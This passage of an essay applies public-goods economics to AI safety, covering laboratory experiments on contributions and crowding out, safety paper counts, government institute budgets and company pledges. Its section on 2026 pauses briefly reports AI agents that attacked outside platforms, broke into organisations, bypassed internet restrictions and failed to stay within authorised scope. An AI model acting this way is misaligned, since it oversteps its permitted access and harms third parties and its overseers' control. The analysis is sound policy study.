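In Palfrey and Prisbrey's experiment, each player drew a new private value every round for the tokens they kept, equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20 francs (the laboratory's currency). A token put in the group account paid every member 3, 6, 10 or 15 francs, depending on the version of the game. If the group account paid 6, a player who drew 4 gained 2 francs for each token they gave, and a player who drew 12 lost 6.

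| Return on a token given | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|
| Above 100% | 96% |
| 71% | 36% |
| 67% | 27% |
| 30% | about as low as the error rate |

The error rate is about 4 percent, the share of tokens that players kept even though giving them would have earned more for both the player and the group. Apart from these mistakes, players who gained from contributing did contribute, as the model predicts. Most of the giving at a loss came from players who lost only a little by it. At A's total of 60, another dollar of safety is worth 50 cents to B and 17 cents to C, so these results suggest that B would contribute occasionally and C hardly ever.

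Experience made people less generous. Inexperienced players were as likely to give as to keep when the return was about 61 percent, but experienced players reached that point at about 71 percent. When the group account paid 3 francs to each member, anyone who gave up a token worth more than 12 francs lost more than the whole group gained. Experienced players gave up such a token once in 129 opportunities.

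In the published version, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (1997), Palfrey and Prisbrey found that warm glow differed from person to person and was small on average. They rejected altruism, meaning concern for what others earn, as an explanation.

### Does inequality lower the total?

Fisher and colleagues compared their mixed groups with uniform groups from earlier experiments. In the last round, uniform groups with the low return had contributed 3.65 percent of their tokens, and those with the high return had contributed 26.35 percent. The mixed groups' average contribution fell between those of the low-return and high-return uniform groups in 18 of 20 rounds.

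A mixed group could contribute less than the midpoint if its low-return members discouraged the rest, which Fisher and colleagues call poisoning the well, or more if its high-return members encouraged the others. There were hints of both effects, as high-return players gave less than their counterparts in uniform groups in 16 of 20 rounds, and low-return players gave more than theirs in 15. These differences were mostly too small to be reliable in individual rounds. When Fisher and colleagues pooled the rounds, they more often found a significant shortfall, both in the total and among the high-return players.

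Inequality seems to have had a larger effect in Palfrey and Prisbrey's experiment. In 118 of 256 ten-round games, a player made only choices that maximised their own earnings, compared with 7 of 76 in earlier experiments with uniform groups. Their procedures and choice of students didn't cause this difference, because when they ran a session in which everyone had a return of 30 percent, contributions started high and declined, as in the earlier experiments. Telling players one another's values didn't make them more generous. Inequality may not be the whole explanation, though, because the players' values also changed every round, which may have made them think harder about each decision.

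Results from later experiments differ on whether unequal returns raise or lower contributions. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2013), in *Heterogeneous reactions to heterogeneity in returns from public goods*, found that unequal returns lowered average contributions. They also studied uncertainty about one's own return. Reuben and Riedl (2013) found that unequal returns raised average contributions.

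Cooperation may depend on how group members differ. Kolle (2014), in *Heterogeneity and Cooperation*, compared groups whose members valued the good differently with groups whose members differed in how much of it they could produce. Unequal valuations reduced cooperation compared with uniform groups, while unequal capabilities increased and stabilised it.

*Heterogeneity and cooperation* attributes this to the effect of each contribution on the other members. Suppose a dollar given by anyone brings each of four members 40 cents. If one member becomes twice as capable, each dollar she gives brings the other three a total of $2.40 instead of $1.20. If she instead values the good twice as much, she gets 80 cents from her own dollar, but the other three still get only $1.20. The others therefore have more reason to contribute in return when she is more capable. On this view, a developer that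 is unusually good at safety research would do more for cooperation than one that is unusually worried.

An earlier version, *Heterogeneity and Cooperation in Privileged Groups* (2012), studies what Olson called privileged groups, in which at least one member would gain by supplying some of the good alone. A is such a member. Unequal valuations again had negative effects, compared with groups that had no such member. Fisher and colleagues mention a similar result from 1988. Brookshire, Coursey and Redington gave one or two players a reason to provide the good alone and found no conclusive evidence that this raised the group's total. The total should have risen if everyone else had behaved as before, so the others may have given less.

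### Conditional cooperation and disputed fairness

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, call the decline of voluntary contributions over time a lingering puzzle. A leading explanation is conditional cooperation, a willingness to give if others do. Suppose three members of a four-person group start by giving $5 each, and then each give the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. If the fourth member never gives, the contributions of these three fall by a third every round. Although none of the three is selfish, they give only 13 cents each by the tenth round.

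The equilibrium model predicts that A will make up for some or all of the money C withdraws, but a conditional cooperator would withdraw money too. When actors who think the risk is low refuse to pay, they may therefore shift the cost to the most worried actors or cause the whole effort to shrink, depending on whether the others are conditional cooperators.

Unequal valuations complicate conditional cooperation because people can disagree about what counts as a matching contribution. Suppose each of four players has $10. Two get 75 cents from every dollar in the group account, and two get 30 cents. The table shows what three plausible norms require if the high-valuation players give everything.

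| Norm | Each low-valuation player gives | High-valuation players end with | Low-valuation players end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | $10.00 | $30.00 | $12.00 |
| Contributions in proportion to benefit | $4.00 | $21.00 | $14.40 |
| Equal final earnings | $0.53 | $15.79 | $15.79 |

Everyone ends with more than $10 under all three norms, but the high-valuation players do best with equal contributions and the low-valuation players with equal earnings. A low-valuation player who gives 53 cents is a free rider under one norm but fair under another. If the high-valuation players see this as free-riding and stop giving, everyone earns less.

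The same disagreement may explain why punishment works less well in such groups. In many experiments, players see what the others gave and can then pay to reduce another player's earnings. When everyone values the good equally, free riders are easy to identify, and the threat of punishment usually raises contributions. Kolle found that unequal valuations weakened these sanctions. A player who believes that 53 cents was a fair contribution will probably resent a fine for it.

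AI developers can also punish one another, for instance by criticising a rival's safety record or hiring away its worried staff. A developer that believes the risk is low may see this as an attack by a competitor rather than as enforcement of a rule it accepts.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people completed an online game in which two companies develop a technology. The experiment varied the size of the risk, and players' positions changed during the race, but it did not make safety worth more to some players than to others.

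Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The leader won 100 points, or the players split them if they were tied.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ends with 59 points. Choosing Unsafe just once wins the player the whole prize, and even in the 90 percent version the chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so the player can expect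 about 99 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60 percent as at 90 percent, and their attitudes to risk, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Their regressions and test statistics point to more unsafe play there than at the higher risks, although one figure caption states the opposite.

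The clearest pattern, from exploratory analysis, was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. This looks like conditional cooperation, though players may also have been trying not to fall behind. Because earlier choices influence later ones, the figure doesn't measure the causal effect of one Unsafe choice on the next.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both companies had been safe in the previous round, but this result was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant without each player's first choice. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

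Safety was not a public good in this game, because a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk. The players' attitudes to risk were the closest thing to differing valuations, and they made no detectable difference. This exploratory result about anonymous strangers is only weak evidence that a worried developer should show its rivals it is holding back, rather than try to convince them that the risk is 90 percent instead of 60.

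### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The table gives the average share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds, based on 60 player records for each model and 340 for humans.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
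| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

The averages don't show how much behaviour varied. Some people were cautious throughout and others reckless, while most models stayed within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, so its 33 percent average combines two extremes.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time with three, four and five companies, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, though the payoffs also changed with the number of companies.

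Telling a model what sort of executive it represented had a much larger effect. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested with all six descriptions, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models were following an instruction, so this result is weak evidence of how a real executive's beliefs would affect a company.

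A model can also choose a move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The comparison with humans used seven other models, some of them far more capable, which may have understood the race better. Even so, a model that matches the human average is a poor substitute for a human player and an even poorer substitute for a company.

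### From known payoffs to disputed beliefs

In the standard game, even a player with a 30 percent return knows that the group account pays out, because the experimenter has fixed the payments and everyone will collect them within the hour. A developer that thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely doubts that safety spending is worth much to anyone, including the worried developer that pays for it. It may see that spending as a mistake or as marketing, and feel no obligation to match it. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate how readily actors who think the risk is low would reciprocate a worried actor's contributions.

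When actors disagree about the risk, new evidence can also change how much they value safety. Valuations in the laboratory were fixed, and no argument could have persuaded Fisher's players that their tokens were worth 0.8 cents instead of 2. A developer that puts the risk at 1 percent might raise its estimate after seeing a rival's test results, and it would then value safety more without having become more generous.

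Companies and states may be less generous than students. The people who set their safety budgets answer to investors or voters. They also have more time to work out where their interest lies, and Palfrey and Prisbrey's players gave less after a few more rounds of practice.

The gaps in valuation may also be larger outside the laboratory. Fisher's high-return players got back two and a half times as much per token as the low-return players, while the risk estimates of the two developers, 20 percent and 1 percent, differ by a factor of twenty. In Palfrey and Prisbrey's data, even players with a 30 percent return gave almost nothing. A developer that expects to get back one cent from each dollar would have even less reason to give, unless the spending also attracted customers.

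## Who contributes to AI safety today?

Nobody records all contributions to AI safety, so the evidence comes from research papers, government budgets and a few costly decisions by companies. In the pure public-good model, among companies of similar wealth, only the one or two most worried contribute, and the largest states contribute unless they see almost no danger. The companies' record roughly fits this prediction, but the states' record doesn't, because Britain's safety institute has a far larger budget than its American counterpart.

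### Three companies publish most of the research

Published research is close to a pure public good, so it offers the fairest test of the model. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, counts safety papers from nine companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled the papers published up to July 2025, and the institute added those from the following ten months. The count covers research relevant to extreme risks, such as methods for looking inside models or testing them for dangerous abilities. It excludes work on factual errors, as well as the documents that companies publish alongside new models.

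| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers. Google DeepMind published the most in 2023, OpenAI was ahead by one paper in 2024, and Anthropic has led since then. Because there is no sole supplier, this looks most like the version of the model with wealth effects, in which an actor almost as worried as the most worried one also contributes. But papers also help a company recruit, since many researchers want to publish, so even a company that saw no danger might publish a few.

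Between 2024 and 2025, the figures look like crowding out, as Anthropic published nine more papers and the other companies together published eight fewer. But in the first five months of 2026, the others published 16 papers, nearly twice their monthly rate in 2025, while Anthropic kept up its pace. Because the counts are small and the compiler changed in mid-2025, chance or small differences in how papers were selected could explain both changes.

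Other researchers have counted safety research differently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) credited a paper to a company if the company's website carried it or the first author worked there. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divided each paper among institutions by their share of the authors, and used the broader category of safety and reliability. By that method, the companies in the study published 255 such papers between January 2020 and March 2025 (20 percent of their research on generative AI), and the universities published 438 (14 percent of theirs). The Future of Life Institute's count leaves out universities, although they supplied more of this research than companies did. The companies' papers were concentrated in testing and alignment, which also help a company sell a reliable product.

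Some companies also pay for other people's research. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, and a $7.5 million commitment by OpenAI to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic pays and mentors research fellows for four months at a time. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer outside researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to $1,000. The Future of Life Institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at the other six companies. Four of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, release models that anyone can download, which lets researchers study them closely. These releases are hard to count as a contribution to safety because they also let anyone remove the safeguards.

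Staff and computing power would be better measures than papers of how much a company puts into safety, but companies disclose little about either. Z.ai reported in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it has a safety centre with at least ten technical employees, who work on immediate problems such as users tricking its models into breaking their rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each described several safety teams, but outsiders can't tell from a list of teams whether 1 percent or 20 percent of a company's researchers work on safety.

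### What the safety grades measure

The index also grades each company's conduct. Seven experts in AI and its governance judged the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. They could award up to 4.3 points in each area. The existential safety area covers preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
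|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The same three companies lead both tables, partly because the number of safety papers is one of the indicators used for the grades. The gaps between companies are smaller in the grades than in the paper counts. This may be because much of what the experts graded is product safety, which has a private return, or legal compliance. Several companies updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

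The grades are a poor measure of what a company gives up. A company gives up far less by publishing a framework than by delaying a model, and the experts chose their own weights for the indicators. They relied mainly on public information, so they could not always distinguish a careless company from a secretive one, and they had to assume that official reports were truthful. The indicators include answering the Future of Life Institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that disagreed with the statement would lose credit however carefully it tested its models. Mistral did not answer the survey. It told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to building models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

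For a weakest-link good, the lowest grades matter more than the highest. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. If xAI builds systems as capable as Anthropic's, Anthropic's own safety work, which earned a C+, will do little to protect anyone from them.

### Britain and the United States

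Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and funds research. The government planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over the four years to 2029/30, this would raise the institute's budget by half.

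The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. Lawmakers set aside "up to" $10 million for it for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the president has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by 28 percent, excluding projects earmarked by Congress. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A House committee has also advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

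The table compares these sums with the size of each economy, taking Britain's as £3 trillion a year and America's as $30 trillion.

| | Annual budget | Per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025 plan | £60m | £20 |
| Britain, with the £120m spread over four years | £90m | £30 |
| United States, 2026 | $10m | $0.33 |
| United States, president's request for 2027 | $28m | $0.93 |
| United States, draft bill | $100m | $3.33 |

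Relative to the size of its economy, Britain provides about 60 times as much in its 2025 plan as America does in its 2026 budget. The gap depends on what counts as safety work. Lawmakers set aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, and if all of that counted, Britain would still provide about 11 times as much. On the other hand, some of the American centre's own work isn't about safety. Its listed focus areas include spreading the use of AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026).

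The American centre may also contribute less to the public good than you would expect from its budget. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director, according to an Albanian summary of an Associated Press report, *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. Unpublished test results can still help the government and the company whose model the centre tested, but other developers and states can't use them.

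A wider comparison would need comparable figures, including staff numbers, for the European Union's AI Office and the institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It would also need a common definition of safety spending, because some of these bodies are part of larger agencies and others mainly enforce rules. Companies bear the cost of complying with those rules, and that cost does not appear in any government's safety budget.

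### What happened in NATO

Military alliances are the best-studied case of countries sharing the cost of a public good. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that an alliance's larger members would bear a disproportionate share of its costs. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5 percent, Italy 4.1 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Across 14 NATO members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

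Portugal was the main exception, and without it the correlation rises to 0.73. The country had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share, 7.7 percent, while fighting to keep its colonies in Africa. That spending largely served a goal that only Portugal had. A developer that tests a chatbot to please its customers is likewise spending largely for its own benefit.

Todd Sandler and John Forbes (1980), in *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO*, found that the link between a member's size and its defence burden weakened after the alliance changed its strategy in the late 1960s. American nuclear weapons had deterred attacks on every member. The new strategy relied more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the country where they are stationed, so smaller members had more reason to pay for their own. More recently, some of the members spending the highest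 shares of GDP on defence have been on the alliance's eastern edge. NATO estimated that Poland would spend about 4.5 percent in 2025 and the United States about 3.2 percent.

Britain leads the larger United States in AI safety, whereas in NATO in 1964 the larger members tended to carry a disproportionate share of the burden. National benefits may help explain Britain's lead. HM Treasury presents its security package partly as a way to give investors the confidence to build in Britain, and the AI minister wants the country to lead the world in AI safety. Testing models also gives British officials early knowledge of threats to their own hospitals and banks. Another country that reads the AI Security Institute's reports gets none of the investment and less of the expertise.

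The British package also combines public and private contributions. The government will spend £100 million on a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they bring in a government as a customer.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

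Companies' decisions to hold back are harder to count than papers, but they can cost much more. Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped this pledge in version 3.0 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy also allows Anthropic to compare the risks from its models with those from other companies' models, so a careless rival can make it easier for Anthropic to justify going ahead.

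In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported criticism from the experts behind the index, who said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Some of the companies made their restraint depend on what competitors do.

As the theory of weakest-link goods predicts, even a very worried developer has little reason to promise restraint unconditionally. A developer that had stopped worrying or wanted more revenue would also drop the promise, so the revision doesn't show whether Anthropic now values safety differently. Anthropic's 46 papers are a more permanent contribution than its pledge, which it could withdraw by revising a document.

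The companies still support restraint in principle. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of them attach conditions, including that companies in several countries stop at the same time under rules that others can verify. None has offered to go first, and their offers to match one another require no sacrifice until another company acts.

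### Pauses after a company's own incidents

Companies paused some work in 2026 without waiting for rivals. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

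Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. According to the Press Trust of India, it did so because an agent had bypassed internet restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,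 a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

All these decisions followed problems with the company's own systems, so self-interest is the simplest explanation. Unreleased models normally can't hurt customers, but these reached outside organisations during training and testing, so the company risked lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation before releasing them. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the incidents increased pressure on governments to regulate. Even a company that ignored the danger to others would have had good reasons to stop and repair its controls.

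OpenAI's condition for resuming training in September also suggests that its pause was not part of an exchange with rivals. It said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which depends on its own progress and not on what rivals do. A company that paused as part of an exchange would be more likely to set a condition about its rivals, such as staying paused for as long as they do.

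But an incident can also raise a company's estimate of the risk, which would make it value safety more for everyone's sake as well as its own. Anthropic may also have been matching OpenAI, since it described its pause less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its first one. A pause by a company that had suffered no incident would be better evidence of matching.

The pauses were also short and partial. A two-week pause is less than 3 percent of the 18-month race in Gan's calibration, and there is no public estimate of how much revenue or progress OpenAI or Anthropic lost. The incidents have created costs for others too. Britain's budget includes £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

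### Letting outsiders watch

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development: placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

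In the clearest case of matching on record, one company made an unconditional offer and a close rival promised the same within days. Anthropic chose a step that it could take alone and that might make the other two steps easier by letting rivals see each company's progress.

How much either company is giving up depends more on the details than on the promise. Evaluators constrain a company if they can read internal test results and publish a warning, but if they need its permission to say anything, they mainly improve its reputation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote that Amodei was right, but his statement did not commit xAI to anything.

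Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta could have had a private motive for the delay, since a company that releases a faulty product suffers much of the damage. Its nine safety papers and lack of grants for outside researchers are also consistent with a private motive. But they are equally consistent with a company that values shared research highly and relies on Anthropic and Google DeepMind to supply it.

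### Why giving less doesn't mean caring less

Someone who saw only A's and B's contributions might conclude that B didn't care about safety, when B was relying on A. They could see how much B valued safety only if A stopped contributing.

The amounts are also hard to interpret when both actors pay. If the pure model applied to the British and American governments, and a dollar bought the same amount of safety in both countries, they would value the next dollar of safety spending equally, even though one gives several times as much as the other. The larger contributor might have more money to spare, take more of the possible losses into account, or believe the risk is higher.

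How actors respond to one another is better evidence of how much they value safety than how much they contribute. If Britain published more because the American centre had stopped publishing, this would suggest that British officials valued the missing research and were replacing it. Britain did increase its institute's funding a few months after Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped. But the British government attributed the increase to growing threats, and we can't tell which was the cause from a single increase that also followed a summer of AI incidents.

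Companies' statements about the danger don't show conclusively how much they value safety either. The experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute found that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI often didn't match their companies' commercial decisions or positions on legislation. A leader might exaggerate a concern for safety to reassure customers, or understate it to avoid being asked to contribute.

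## Do government institutes and mandates displace private safety effort?

If companies respond to Britain's extra funding for its AI Security Institute by doing less safety work themselves, total safety effort will rise by less than the funding alone would provide. Economists call this response crowding out. In the model of voluntary contributions, its size depends mainly on who pays the tax that funds the public spending.

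### Who pays the tax

In the wide-gap example, A, B and C each have a wealth of 100 and put weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on safety. A supplies 50 and the others supply nothing. Suppose the government taxes A 10 and spends the money on safety. A has 90 left, but the government has already supplied 10, so the total A wants is

0.5 × (90 + 10) = 50

A therefore gives 40, and the total stays at 50. The government now spends 10 that A would have spent anyway.

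If the government taxes C instead, A still has all of its 100. A wants total safety spending to be 0.5 × (100 + 10) = 55, so it gives 45. The tax raises 10 but adds only 5 to safety. A law that makes B spend 10 on safety has the same effect, because A doesn't care whose money it is.

| Policy | A gives voluntarily | Government or mandated spending | Total | Share displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
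| None | 50 | 0 | 50 | |
| Tax of 10 on A | 40 | 10 | 50 | All |
| Tax of 10 on C | 45 | 10 | 55 | Half |
| B must spend 10 | 45 | 10 | 55 | Half |
| Tax of 60 on A | 0 | 60 | 60 | Five sixths |

The displaced share is half because A would put half of any extra wealth into safety, and C's tax is like extra wealth to A. In the example without wealth effects, A wants a total of 60 regardless of its wealth, so it would cut its giving by the full 10 whoever paid the tax. A large AI company may be closer to this case, since a few million dollars hardly changes what it can afford.

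Displacement ends once A stops contributing. A tax of 50 on A would replace its whole contribution, and each further dollar of tax would add a dollar to safety. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, argue that this limit matters in practice because a government could collect enough to supply close to the efficient amount. If the government taxed A, B and C equally, A would stop giving once the tax reached 25 each. The government could then raise the tax to about 34 each to reach the efficient total of about 102.

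When actors don't know one another's incomes, the results are similar for taxes of a fixed amount. Barbieri and Malueg find that a tax on actors who never give, or give only when their income is high, raises total provision by less than the government spends, while a tax on those who always give leaves it unchanged. But a percentage tax on income can reduce the total, because it makes after-tax incomes less variable, which can lower average giving.

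### Paying part of the bill

A government can also subsidise A's contribution instead of doing the work itself. Suppose it refunds 30 cents of every dollar that anyone spends on safety and covers the cost with equal taxes on A, B and C. Another dollar of safety then costs A 80 cents, which is 70 cents after the refund plus 10 cents in tax. A buys 62.5 units. The refund is 18.75, so each actor pays 6.25 in tax.

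If the government had collected the same taxes and spent the 18.75 on safety directly, the total would have been only 56.25. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that a higher subsidy rate always raises the total under this sort of scheme, as long as actors want more of both safety and private consumption when they become richer.

The result depends on where the refund comes from. Suppose the government fixes its safety budget at 18.75, pays the refunds out of that, and spends the rest on safety. A knows that each dollar it claims leaves the government a dollar less to spend, so the total is 56.25 at any rate of subsidy. A government that wants companies to give more should therefore pay the refunds with new money rather than from an institute's existing budget.

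### Taxes in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993), students played in groups of three, each with seven tokens per round. Unlike the standard public-goods game, this one had an equilibrium in which everyone gave something. At that equilibrium, each student gave three tokens and earned 61 cents, and nobody could gain by changing their choice alone. If all three gave six, each earned $1.09.

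A second set of students faced a tax of two tokens each, which went straight to the public good. They should have given one more token voluntarily, for the same total of three. Each student played 20 rounds and changed groups every four rounds.

| | Equilibrium | Average contribution, including tax |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 3 | 2.78 |
| Tax of 2 | 3 | 3.35 |

The tax of 2 raised the average by 0.57, so students offset 71.5 percent of it. In the last round before each change of groups, when they had no reason to build up goodwill, they offset 84 percent.

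Two more versions of the game, with 18 students each, tested whether the layout of the payoff table had caused the difference. The average contributions were 3.35 and 3.50, so the layout doesn't seem to be the cause. Andreoni suggests that the tax made generous players less afraid of being exploited, since each knew the others would give at least two tokens. Taxed students gave four or more tokens 39 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for untaxed students.

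The tax also raised the average more simply, by making it impossible to give fewer than two tokens. Without the tax, students gave no tokens or one token in 16 percent of their choices. Raising all of those choices to two would have added 0.25 to the average, nearly half of the observed increase. This part of the increase fits the theory, in which taxing people more than they would have given raises the total.

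The size of the effect is uncertain. *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* (Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, 2004) repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. All the players in Andreoni's experiment valued the good equally, so it didn't test whether a worried player would offset a tax on an unworried one.

### Why charities lose donations after a grant

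Outside the laboratory, the evidence for crowding out is much weaker. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a meta-analysis by De Wit and Bekkers, combines earlier estimates of how donations respond to government support. An additional dollar from the government was associated with an average fall of 64 cents in private donations in experiments, but an average rise of 6 cents in studies of real donations. About two thirds of all the estimates were negative and a third were positive.

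Donors in an experiment know exactly what the government has given, but real donors may not hear about a grant until long after the charity receives it. They may also take the grant as a sign that the charity is good. And they may get a warm glow from giving, which experiments with anonymous tokens mostly remove.

But studies of real donations can also miss crowding out. After a hurricane, both the government and private donors give more, so the two rise together even if each public dollar displaces some private money. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) describes an earlier study by Payne that addressed this problem. The study used changes in government payments to individuals in each state to predict which charities would get larger grants for reasons unrelated to their popularity. With this method, the estimate of crowding out rose from zero to about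 50 percent.

Andreoni and Payne then asked who was responding to the grants, the donors or the charities. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, most of which provided social services, housing or food. On average, a $1,000 grant had these effects:

- The charity spent $137 less on fundraising.
- It lost $772 in donations because it was asking for less.
- Donors gave $45 more in direct response to the grant.

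Donations fell by $727 in all. After counting the money it saved on fundraising, the charity was $410 better off. In other versions of the analysis, which included different kinds of charities, donors' own reactions accounted for up to 30 percent of the crowding out.

A government can require a charity to keep raising money as a condition of its grant. By Andreoni and Payne's estimates, a charity that continued fundraising would keep its existing donations and gain the extra $45. The government could have done little if donors had cut their giving because it had already paid.

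Comparing applicants gives a more optimistic result. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes a study of about 5,000 British charities that applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. The study compared the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants before and after the decision. The grants didn't reduce charities' other income, and they slightly increased it for medium-sized charities. The two groups' incomes had followed similar trends before the decision, so it's less likely that the winners were simply becoming more popular.

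### Does public money displace company research?

Studies of government support for industrial research may be a better guide to AI companies than studies of charities. They usually compare how much of its own money a subsidised company spends with what it would have spent without the subsidy. If it spends the same, total research spending rises by the amount of the subsidy, and economists say there is no additionality. If it spends less, the subsidy has crowded out private money.

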